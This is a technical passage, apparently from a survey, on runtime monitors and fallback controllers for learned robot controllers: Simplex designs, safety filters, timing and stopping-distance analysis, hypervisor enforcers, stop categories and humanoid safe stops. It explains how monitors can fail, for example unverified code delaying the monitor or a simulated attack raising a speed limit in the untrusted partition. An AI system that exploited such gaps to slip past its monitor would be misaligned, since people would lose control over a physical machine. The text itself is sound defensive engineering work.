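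*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that also handles the return of control from the fallback to the unverified controller. A programmer declares a module with an unverified controller, a verified fallback, a checking period *Δ*, and tests for when to switch in each direction. The compiler then generates the monitor and the code that connects the parts.

The monitor gives control to the fallback if any sequence of commands, however unlikely, could take the robot out of the recoverable set within two periods. It checks two periods ahead because the next check may be a whole period away and the fallback may take up to another period to run. It returns control to the learned controller once the robot is in a smaller region from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the recoverable set within two periods.

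Suppose the braking robot can also accelerate at 3 m/s² and that *Δ* is 0.1 s. At 1.5 m/s, the worst case is that the learned controller accelerates fully for 0.2 s. The robot would then be 0.36 m closer and moving at 2.1 m/s, and it would need another 0.735 m to stop. The monitor therefore hands over at about 1.1 m, even if the learned controller is already braking, compared with 0.58 m for the one-cycle check of the +1 m/s² command. This check is more conservative, but it requires only the range of commands the learned controller can issue.

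Accelerating fully for 0.2 s from rest and then stopping again would move the robot 12 cm, so control can return to the learned controller if the stopped robot is at least 12 cm from the obstacle. If it has stopped at 5 cm, a fallback that only brakes will keep it there permanently. Desai and colleagues add a condition that the fallback must eventually bring the robot into the smaller region, for example by backing away, which is necessary for the mission but not for the safety proof.

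The proof shows by induction that, at all times, either the fallback is in control and the state is recoverable, or the learned controller is in control and nothing it does can cause an escape within one period. It assumes that the fallback can keep the robot safe from every state in the declared region, that each program runs on schedule, and that every command falls in the known range. The programmer has to establish the first assumption with separate tools. For their drones, Desai and colleagues also assumed trustworthy position estimates, no wind, and fixed obstacles whose locations were known in advance.

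They tested the framework on drones in simulation and in flight. In one test, the unverified controller was a widely used autopilot that cut its flight time so aggressively that it overshot corners and could hit obstacles. The autopilot alone took 10 seconds on average to fly a course of four waypoints, the fallback alone took 24, and the two together under the monitor took 14.

In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 km, the fallback controllers took over 109 times, averting a potential failure each time. The unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor correctly chose the fallback, but the computer did not run it in time. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent this, though they did not test one. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, which assumes on-time execution,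 but they show that a correct switching rule protects a robot only if the computer meets its deadlines.

A robot usually has several requirements, and Desai and colleagues gave the drone a separate module for each. One module checked the planned route, where they had deliberately inserted faults. Another kept the drone close to the route, and a third landed it while it still had enough charge to come down from its maximum height. The proofs for the separate modules combine into one for the whole drone as long as no two modules control the same output.

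If one module switches to its fallback, another may have to switch too, and Desai and colleagues leave this coordination to future work. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a follow-up that runs on the widely used Robot Operating System, simulates two small wheeled robots with monitors for collisions, the boundary of their area, and battery charge. When several monitors raise an alarm at once, a ranking set by hand determines which fallback runs, with collisions first and the battery last.

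Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that works in a similar way and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. It might cross a forbidden boundary while climbing away from the ground. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the boundary, but it takes much more time and money to develop.

### Retraining the controller after a mistake

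Returning control to the learned controller is less useful if it will repeat its mistake, so Neural Simplex retrains it while the fallback is in charge. The learned controller keeps proposing actions, but they go to a simulator instead of the motors. The simulator predicts each action's effect over one time step. The controller receives a large penalty for actions the monitor would have rejected, and a reward based on task progress for the others. After retraining, it resumes control of the robot.

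The main test used a simulated rover that had 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and could brake at 1.6 m/s². The rover had to be able to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. At top speed it needs another 0.2 m to brake, and Phan and colleagues added 1 cm for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. The monitor therefore hands control to the fallback if the next sensor reading would fall below 0.41 m. The fallback stops the rover, turns it in a safe direction and drives it until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

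For other machines, the monitor simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control to it if the simulation doesn't trigger another handover. This rule is less cautious than SOTER's because it considers the controller's actual behaviour, whereas SOTER's allows for any command. A poor return rule reduces performance but not safety, because the monitor still checks every action after control returns.

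Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 starting points. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in control for about 71,000 time steps, each of which provided one retraining update. They then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting points and stopped each run at the first action the monitor would have rejected. Retraining reduced the number of stopped runs from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training improved the controller less, presumably because they did not concentrate on the situations in which it had failed.

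The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may come from the controller learning this particular course. The other main test, with a simulated insulin pump, is even weaker evidence of the size of the benefit, because Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the pump's controller. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before it was updated, and in none after 61 updates.

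They also found that a monitor can hide a controller's mistakes from the training process. They trained some controllers to balance a pole upright behind a monitor that replaced each unrecoverable action with a recoverable one, and they used only the replacement for training. When tested without the monitor, these controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Controllers penalized for their own unrecoverable actions during training did so in none. A team that trains a robot behind a monitor should therefore record the actions the controller proposes as well as those the robot carries out.

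As in any Simplex design, the safety proof depends on the monitor and the fallback, not on this retraining. For the rover, the proof assumes that the monitor has access to the full state, that obstacles do not move, and that none protrudes more than 1 cm into the gap between neighbouring sensors.

### Storing a checked plan

Both designs need a verified fallback, which is hard to build for a machine with complicated dynamics. Other designs, such as Black-Box Simplex, use an unverified fallback and check its plans. The fallback in Black-Box Simplex can be a neural network or an optimiser that sometimes gives wrong answers.

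The learned controller proposes one command. The fallback then builds a plan that begins with this command and continues with an escape. The monitor simulates the whole plan and checks that it stays safe, including when the robot repeats the last command forever. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan; otherwise, the monitor keeps the old one. Either way, the robot carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

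For the braking robot at 1.5 m/s, with ten commands a second, the learned controller might propose accelerating at 1 m/s². The fallback's plan would then be one step at +1, five steps at −3, one at −1, and then zero. The robot is then stationary, so repeating the zero keeps it safe. If the obstacle is 1 m away, the plan passes and the robot accelerates for one step. If the fallback then crashes or produces a plan that leads into the obstacle, the robot carries out the remaining braking commands from the plan that passed.

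Mehmood and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe whatever the learned controller and the fallback do, provided that it starts with a safe stored plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one: the learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real fallbacks and monitors will often fail to meet the last two conditions, and the learned controller will then be overridden more often than necessary.

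If the model includes disturbances, the monitor has to check the plan against all of them. If the monitor runs out of time, it rejects the new plan and continues with the old one, so a slow calculation interrupts the task without endangering the robot.

All the experiments were simulated. In one, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots arrived. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

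In the other experiment, groups of F-16s flew towards each other. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, which Mehmood and colleagues applied to larger groups. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but the aircraft made wide detours and the closest pair was 5,342 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex the aircraft flew straighter, and the closest pair was 1,600 feet apart. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, aircraft collided under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

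A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model is exact. Real aircraft would need a larger required separation to cover the model's errors. The calculation would also have to be faster, because the controllers in this test chose a new command every two seconds. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so looking 30 seconds ahead for 15 aircraft, one after another on the same computer, would take about 8 seconds.

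### How switching and filtering compare

A switching monitor needs a prediction of the next state, a test for whether that state is recoverable, and a fallback. The prediction can come from any simulator, and the monitor does not need to use the simulator's inner workings. SOTER also requires the designer to know the full range of possible commands, and Black-Box Simplex requires the model to be accurate over the whole length of a plan.

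A filter needs no separate fallback as long as its program has a solution, but it requires more information about the robot. The designer must write the barrier function as a formula, or at least calculate how it changes with each state variable. The standard quadratic program also requires equations of the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, in which the command enters linearly. The braking robot meets this condition. If the only model is a simulator that predicts the next state without giving the state's rate of change, switching is the simpler choice.

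Switching is too cautious when the proven safe region is smaller than the actual one, when the monitor guards against commands the learned controller would never give, or when the fallback keeps control longer than necessary. A weak fallback also makes switching too cautious, because it can recover from fewer states. A robot whose fallback can only brake has to slow down in front of an obstacle that a more capable fallback would steer around. Shorter checking periods make switching less cautious but can make it more frequent.

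A filter's caution comes mainly from a small *γ*. The filter can slow the robot well before braking is necessary, even if the learned controller was going to brake in time. The effect is strongest close to an obstacle. At 5 cm and with *γ* = 2, the filter allows a steady speed of only about 0.1 m/s, while a switching monitor that runs ten times a second would allow about 0.3 m/s. The difference matters for a robot that has to dock with a charger or reach into a shelf. A larger *γ* makes the filter less cautious, but it then brakes later and harder, more like a switching monitor.

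In a 1995 study, the developers of the F-16's ground-collision system measured how early an intervention is acceptable. Pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For a robot at a steady speed, the corresponding time is *h*/*v*, and the filter starts to slow the robot when this falls below 1/*γ*. It intervenes half a second before the last moment with *γ* = 2 and a quarter of a second before with *γ* = 4. A designer who knows how early the filter may intervene in a given task can choose *γ* directly.

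## How fast must a robot's monitor act?

The stopping distance *v*²/(2*a*) is correct only if the monitor decides and the brakes respond instantly. In practice both take time, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. If the monitor correctly commands a stop but does so half a second too late, the robot still crashes.

A software agent can usually wait eight seconds for a check, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 12 m in that time, so the result applies to a place the robot has already left. In simulations by Desai and colleagues, a late fallback caused all 34 drone crashes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, concludes that a robot needs a safe way to wait whenever the delay exceeds its remaining safety margin.

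### From event to standstill

Suppose a person steps into a robot's path. Six things have to happen before the robot stands still:

1. **Sensing:** a camera or laser scanner takes its next reading.
2. **Estimation:** software turns the reading into a position and a speed.
3. **Checking:** the monitor tests whether the robot can still recover.
4. **Communication:** the stop command travels to the motor controller.
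5. **Actuation:** the brakes build up force.
6. **Braking:** the robot slows to a standstill.

The reaction time *τ* is the time taken by everything before the braking, and it can be long. *Towards Verifying Safety Properties of Real-Time Probabilistic Systems* (2014) models a work cell that a person shares with an industrial robot. It assumes that recognising the person takes more than 250 ms in 90% of cases, and that the robot's internal processing takes more than 150 ms in 95%. With sensor readings added, the reaction time in that cell is usually above 0.4 s. Newer equipment may well be faster.

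During the reaction time the robot is still following the learned controller. If that controller may accelerate at a rate *p*, the robot travels *vτ* + ½*pτ*² before the brakes take hold, and by then it is moving at *v* + *pτ*. The distance it needs is therefore

*D*(*τ*) = *vτ* + ½*pτ*² + (*v* + *pτ*)²/(2*a*)

A robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 0.375 m to stop if it brakes without delay. If braking is delayed by 0.1 s while the controller accelerates at 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.155 m before braking, reaches 1.6 m/s and needs another 0.43 m to stop, about 0.58 m in total. With a delay of 1 s, it travels 2.0 m before braking, reaches 2.5 m/s and needs another 1.04 m, or 3.04 m in total.

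When delays are long, faster computing helps more than stronger brakes. With a one-second delay, doubling the braking force shortens the distance from 3.04 m to 2.52 m, while halving the delay shortens it to 1.54 m.

A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s also shortens the distance between them until the robot stops. The robot takes 0.63 s to stop with the short delay and 1.83 s with the long one, so the person covers 1.01 m or 2.93 m. The total distance is then about 1.6 m or 6.0 m.

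Robot safety standards use the same calculation. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a protective separation distance, and ISO took this material into the 2025 edition of its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218. The robot must start to stop before a person comes closer than

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

The first three terms are the distances just calculated:

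| Term | Meaning | *τ* = 0.1 s | *τ* = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.01 m | 2.93 m |
| *S*ᵣ | Robot's movement during the reaction time | 0.16 m | 2.00 m |
| *S*ₛ | Robot's movement while braking | 0.43 m | 1.04 m |
| Sum | | 1.6 m | 6.0 m |

The other terms add to this distance. *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The speed of 1.6 m/s is the specification's default for a person whose speed the robot doesn't measure.

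Few kitchens or hospital corridors have 6 m of clear space, so a robot with a slow monitor has to drive slowly. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, where Simplex began, describes an illustrative vehicle that has a laser scanner with a range of 20 m, brakes at 10 m/s² and is allowed to drive at 20 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes exactly 20 m, which leaves no distance for the vehicle to travel before it starts braking. With a delay of 0.1 s, the vehicle could drive at 19.0 m/s at most, and with a delay of 1 s, at 12.4 m/s.

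If the scanner fails, the same vehicle brakes to 10 m/s and continues on sonar, which detects obstacles up to 5 m ahead. At that range, a one-second delay would cut the permitted speed by more than half, to 4.1 m/s. A given delay uses up a larger share of a sensor's range when that range is shorter.

### Between two checks

A monitor that runs ten times a second takes no readings during the 0.1 s between checks. If it only tests whether the current state is recoverable, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s passes when it is 0.40 m from a wall and needs 0.375 m to stop. At the next check the robot is 0.25 m away, and it will hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s even under full braking. Checking one cycle ahead avoids this because the monitor can predict where the wall will be. It can't predict that a person will step out from behind a shelf just after a reading. Up to one full interval can then pass before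 the monitor has any data on the person, so the designer has to add that interval to *τ*.

In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) require separate proofs that the monitor samples often enough to catch a rising risk and that the system returns to a lower risk within a bounded time. They generate both proofs automatically. Network delays need similar treatment. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes an earlier design, Net-Simplex, that accounts for a bounded network delay when calculating the recoverable region.

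Expressing the margin as time often helps because a scheduler can compare it directly with the time a computation needs. For automated cars, *The Safety Shell* (2023) defines the "last safe intervention time" as how long the car can stay on its present course before it must begin an emergency manoeuvre.

Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, shows why a plain "safe" or "unsafe" is not enough for this comparison. If a new control law takes 20 ms to compute and check, and the current one remains certified for another 19 ms, the current state is safe but the new law will arrive too late. Malik's method converts a safety margin into remaining time before the robot is deployed. If the margin *h* never shrinks faster than a known rate *α*(*h*), the time left is at least

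*Φ* = ∫ d*s*/*α*(*s*), taken from the smallest allowed margin up to the present one

For the braking robot at a steady speed, this is again *h*/*v*, where *h* is the distance left over after full braking. The scheduler needs only this number and does not have to simulate the robot.

The scheduler then applies two thresholds to the remaining time. Let *Δt* be the interval between checks, and *L* the longest time that computing, sending, verifying and installing a new control law can take. The scheduler requests a new law when the remaining time falls to *L* + 2*Δt*, and switches to the fallback when it falls to *Δt*. One of the two extra intervals allows for the scheduler detecting the crossing late. The other ensures that the old law has one interval of validity left when the new one arrives.

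With *Δt* = 0.1 s and *L* = 0.2 s, the robot moving at 1.5 m/s requests a new law when 0.4 s remain, at 0.975 m from the obstacle. If none arrives, the fallback takes over at 0.525 m.

Malik proves that the system stays safe under these rules, but the proof assumes the switch to the fallback is instantaneous. If the brakes take 50 ms to engage, the robot moves another 7.5 cm at full speed, and the designer has to add that distance to the threshold. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task. A robot whose new control laws keep arriving late will end up on the fallback.

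### Why the average is the wrong measure

All these margins depend on the longest delay that can occur. The worst-case execution time of a program is an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. Suppose a check takes 5 ms, except that one in 10,000 takes 200 ms. The average is about 5.02 ms, but a robot that runs the check ten times a second performs 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, and about 29 of them take 200 ms. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 30 cm during each of these slow checks.

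Engineers can calculate the maximum running time of a program with a fixed number of steps on a simple processor. This is much harder for neural networks on graphics processors. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) explain in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that the hardware and software frameworks for neural networks are designed for good average speed. As a result, delays vary widely, especially when several networks compete for the same memory and caches.

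Measuring run times doesn't establish an upper limit either, because a later run could take longer than any in the test. The robot can tolerate a late result from the learned controller if it has something safe to do instead, such as following the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex. However, the code that switches to this fallback must never be late.

### Enforcers for logic, timing and physics

The Software Engineering Institute requires its monitors, which it calls enforcers, to replace unsafe commands (logic), do so by a deadline (timing), and have the intended effect on the moving machine (physics).

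de Niz, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, explain the idea with a drone that has to stay inside a fenced area. The logical enforcer replaces any movement command that would take the drone out of the recoverable set. To account for physics, it intervenes before the drone reaches the fence, at a distance equal to the furthest the drone can fly in one period plus the furthest its momentum can carry it after the correction.

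Timing is harder because the drone's computer runs several programs, and most of them are unverified. Under a common scheme, programs that run more often get priority, and every program is guaranteed to finish on time if together they need no more than about 69% of the processor's time. A program that needs 2 ms every 10 ms uses 20%. The guarantee no longer holds if a program exceeds its stated worst-case time, as unverified code would if it entered an endless loop.

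Such a loop can keep other programs, including the monitor, from running, and the program stuck in it never sends its command. Operating systems can solve the first problem by giving each program a time budget and pausing any program that uses it up, so the others can continue. But the drone still has no command from the paused program.

De Niz and colleagues therefore add a temporal enforcer, a small verified routine that runs at the last moment before the deadline and issues a default command such as "hover". If the main program may use 40 ms and the routine needs at most 1 ms, the system reserves 41 ms in advance. The main program's delayed command may still arrive later, based on old sensor readings, so the designer has to decide whether the drone should ignore it.

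They tried this on a small commercial drone. A person with a game controller played the unpredictable component, and six cameras tracked the drone's position. The logical enforcer expressed each check as a logic problem and passed it to Z3, a general-purpose solver. The team stored earlier results to speed up the solver but never obtained a guaranteed limit on how long it would take. When the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence.

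The paper does not include a count of these interventions, so the experiment is little evidence of how often they occur. But it shows that a monitor with provably correct logic can itself miss the deadline.

A bug or an attack in the unverified code could also damage the enforcers. de Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, argues that memory protection alone is not enough because it does not prevent delays. The institute addresses this with a mixed-trust design. The unverified software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A verified hypervisor, a small layer of software that divides the real computer among virtual machines, runs below it. The hypervisor holds the temporal enforcer and the timer that starts it, out of the unverified software's reach.

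The virtual machine must respond within the deadline minus the enforcer's worst-case response time. With a deadline of 100 ms and an enforcer that needs up to 3 ms, the virtual machine has 97 ms. If it has not produced a command by then, the hypervisor issues the default.

### Measured timings on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built a complete Simplex system with a similar design and measured it on two machines. A hypervisor called CLARE splits one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in the untrusted part. The monitor and the fallback controller run in the trusted part, which is the only part that can read the safety-related sensors or drive the motors.

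The first machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. It falls quickly, so the controller issues a command every 4 ms and the monitor runs every 2 ms. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles of the arm and rod and their rates of change. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index drops below 0.1. It also switches to the fallback if the network's latest command is out of date.

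Over 10,000 samples, the monitor never took more than 0.4 microseconds to compute the index. The full loop from the trusted part to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, just within the 4 ms period. At 250 cycles a second, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds. If missed deadlines are independent, seeing none in that time rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about one in 3,300 cycles, or one every 13 seconds. The design can tolerate that rate from the network, whose misses only reduce performance, but the same rate in the trusted part would be worrying.

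The pendulum's monitor also does not check one step ahead, partly because time and computing resources were limited. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say that in their tests, no command made the rod unrecoverable within one cycle. They rely on their calculated region being much smaller than the real one. Simulations with the model's parameters varied by 5% supported this, but did not prove it.

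The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove down a corridor at up to 3 m/s. Its laser scanner delivered ten readings a second, so everything ran on a 100 ms period. A faster processor would not have shortened the reaction time much, because messages between the two parts took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials.

As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person confirms that it may continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop triggered within one 100 ms period.

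The rover's guarantee is weaker than the pendulum's. The team set the distances for the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, and the trusted part ran a reduced version of Linux instead of a real-time operating system. All 3,000 measured cycles met the deadline, but they cover only five minutes of driving. The team also kept the side margins small to avoid false alarms in a corridor 2 m wide, reasoning that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. That limit is in the untrusted part, and the team raised it to 2 m/s in a simulated attack. The rover still completed the course, with the monitor sometimes slowing it down.

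### How long to wait for a recovery

A monitor can also act too soon. Some learned controllers adapt to a fault while they run, but they may need a few seconds of poor performance to do it. The monitor's rule for returning control partly determines whether they can finish adapting. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor latched if it keeps control after the danger has passed, until a separate release such as a fixed time or a human decision.

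Shojaei (2026) reports in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* that a latched monitor can suppress even a capable controller. The remedy is a recovery-deadline certificate, which gives the controller a limited time to recover before the monitor treats the recovery as failed. In simulation, this kept the spacecraft's learned controller 94.5% autonomous while the monitor still caught failures to recover.

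The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past results into a bound for the next one. In its standard form, an engineer records *n* recovery times that played no part in training, sorts them, and takes the one with rank

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *α* is the accepted rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 records and *α* = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. The next recovery will then meet it with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the records.

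That probability is an average over all faults. If one fault in 20 is a jammed thruster, the controller could miss the deadline every time a thruster jams and the 95% would still hold. The probability also doesn't carry over to new conditions. Shojaei's controller recovered from 94.4% of one class of faults when they lay within the range it had trained on, but a retrained version recovered from only 57–67% beyond that range. Deadlines calibrated on faults within the range would offer no assurance about faults outside it.

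Very small miss rates are also impractical. The formula gives a finite deadline only if *n* is at least about 1/*α*, so meeting the aviation standard of one in a billion would require about a billion recorded recoveries.

The certificate also doesn't show whether waiting is safe. The statistical deadline is useful only if it comes before the robot leaves the fallback's recoverable set. If a drone usually recovers within two seconds but leaves that set after one, the monitor has to step in within one second.

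Another kind of guarantee has no miss rate because it covers every case within a stated model. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) constructs monitors that return control within a fixed time *T* after any single temporary fault of a listed type. The guarantee does not hold if a second fault occurs or the fault is not on the list.

### Which check fits in which loop

Most robots run several control loops at different speeds, and a check is useful only in a loop slow enough for the check to finish in time. The VLA runs in one of the slower loops. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, produces about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. π0, from the same year, takes about 0.07 s per run on similar hardware, but each run outputs an action chunk, a sequence of motions lasting up to a second that the robot carries out before requesting another. These are typical times with no guaranteed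 maximum, and newer models may be faster.

Language models are slower still: planning by the software agents of He and colleagues could take several seconds per turn.

| Loop | Time available | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and motor control | 2–4 ms | Comparison with a region calculated in advance; freshness of the last command |
| Obstacle avoidance | About 100 ms | Stopping distance; speed limits; a safety filter; a short simulation of the fallback |
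| VLA output | About 0.1–1 s | Simulation of the planned motion before it starts |
| Task planning | Several seconds | Rules on the order of steps; a language model's judgement of the instruction |

Where a check should run also depends on the machine. The reachability calculation by Mehmood and colleagues took 2 ms for seven simple robots, but simulating 15 aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds.

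A slow check can still protect a fast robot if a faster one runs in the meantime. *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses this approach for automated driving. The system runs a full check when it selects a recovery manoeuvre. As the car moves, simpler checks monitor the updated scene and can interrupt the manoeuvre to brake or replan. If no manoeuvre passes the full check, the car brakes, but this braking does not have the same assurance as a checked manoeuvre.

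How useful an alarm is in any of these loops depends on what the robot can still do in response. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for evaluating monitors on VLAs, therefore defines whether a state is recoverable with respect to a specific intervention, within the time left for the attempt. A warning may come early enough for a small correction to the grip but too late for a human operator to take over.

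A language model takes several seconds to evaluate an instruction such as "do not pour that into the baby's bottle", so a robot can use one only when it can wait that long. A robot holding a jug of milk upright can wait. Once it has tilted the jug, the milk will be in the bottle before the model responds, so the robot has to query the model before it starts to pour.

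## What is the safe fallback when a robot cannot simply stop?

Blocking a refund leaves everything as it was, but a robot's physical state can keep changing after a motor command is blocked. Momentum carries the robot forward, gravity pulls on its arms and whatever they hold, and a tilted jug keeps pouring. Many robots need their motors just to hold a position, so sending no command also has physical effects. The robot that brakes in front of a wall is the easy case because it is safe standing still and needs no power to do so.

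Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses industrial robots that lose their authorisation partway through a task. Physical actions can be left half done, and stopping in the middle can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal recommends defining approved exits from an action beforehand and testing them by withdrawing authorisation at random points. For an arm that is pouring boiling water, the approved exit might be to tilt the kettle upright and set it down, which requires the arm to keep moving after it has lost permission to pour.

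### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops the robot but leaves the power on.

| Category | Case it suits | Main weakness |
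|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wheeled robot on a level floor, with brakes that close when power fails | Abrupt; the load may tip or slide |
| 1 | Arm with joint brakes and a gripper that stays shut without power | Needs a working controller until the arm is still |
| 2 | Walking robot that has to keep its balance | A fault can still move the robot |

With spring-loaded brakes, the wheeled robot from the earlier examples can brake at 3 m/s² without power, but stopping that hard may tip its load. A tall box whose centre of mass is 0.7 m above its base and 0.2 m behind its front edge starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds 9.81 × 0.2/0.7, or 2.8 m/s². A controlled stop from 1.5 m/s at 2 m/s² keeps the box upright but takes 0.56 m, compared with 0.375 m at 3 m/s². The recoverable set therefore depends on the load, and the monitor has to intervene earlier when the load is tall.

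**An arm holding a heavy or hot object.** In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* notes that the joints keep turning through inertia when the power is cut, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment.

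Joint brakes also don't keep the object in the gripper. If the gripper opens when it loses power, a 5 kg pot held 1 m above the floor lands 0.45 s later at 4.4 m/s. A gripper that stays shut without power prevents this, but the arm may then freeze with a hot pot above someone's lap. The better fallback is to put the pot down on a clear surface, which requires power, a working controller and the location of that surface.

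A humanoid robot falls in a category 0 stop. It also falls at the end of a category 1 stop unless it has first knelt or lain down. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several responses to a fall and found that the robot's accelerations and joint forces were highest when its motors produced no torque.

Only category 2 lets the robot keep balancing, but *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the manufacturer wenglor, states that designers may not use it for a shutdown when there is danger. If so, no conventional emergency stop leaves a humanoid standing. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that can fall when they lose power. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that publication was planned for around May 2028.

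### A fallback that is a manoeuvre

Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fallback only has to end in a condition the machine can maintain safely. A ground vehicle can stand still, a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in flight, can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

The F-16's Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. It takes over when that path reaches a safety buffer added to the terrain in its digital map. It then rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and that pilots trusted this one partly because it matched their training.

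For this fallback, height takes the place of braking distance. An aircraft that flies at a constant speed *v* in a dive of angle *θ*, and pulls up at *n* g with its wings level, loses a height of

*H* = (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *θ*)/(*n* − 1)]

An aircraft diving at 45° and 400 knots (206 m/s) needs about 305 m (1,000 feet) of height for a 5 g pull-up. Each second it spends rolling level before the pull-up adds 146 m. As with braking, doubling the speed quadruples the height needed for the pull-up.

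The manoeuvre can itself be dangerous. If the navigation system failed, the aircraft might roll upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive when a system it depends on has failed, during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow. The pilot can interrupt it at any time.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and neither gives a success rate because they leave out the crashes it failed to prevent. The counts are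 still evidence from real emergencies, which research on walking robots mostly lacks.

### Stopping, falling and getting up on two legs

A humanoid robot can try to stop upright as its fallback. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a fallback controller that brings a Unitree G1 humanoid to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body. A neural network predicts whether the stop would succeed from the robot's current state. The team trained the network by simulating stops from many states and recording whether the robot fell or hit something.

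On states from five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the states where the stop would fail and 70.0% of those where it would succeed. A simulator determined the outcome of each stop, so these figures measure how well the monitor agrees with the simulator. The team has not yet connected the monitor to the switch that triggers the fallback.

In most failed stops in this task, the robot's legs stood still but its upper body hit something. The fallback controller moved the arms to their final pose without accounting for the surroundings. A stop that keeps the robot upright can therefore still hurt someone standing next to it.

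*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second option for when the robot is unlikely to manage an upright stop. One learned estimator predicts how likely the stop is to succeed, and another measures how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favourable for five consecutive readings, or 0.1 s. Otherwise it switches its motors to damping, which resists movement but doesn't hold the robot up.

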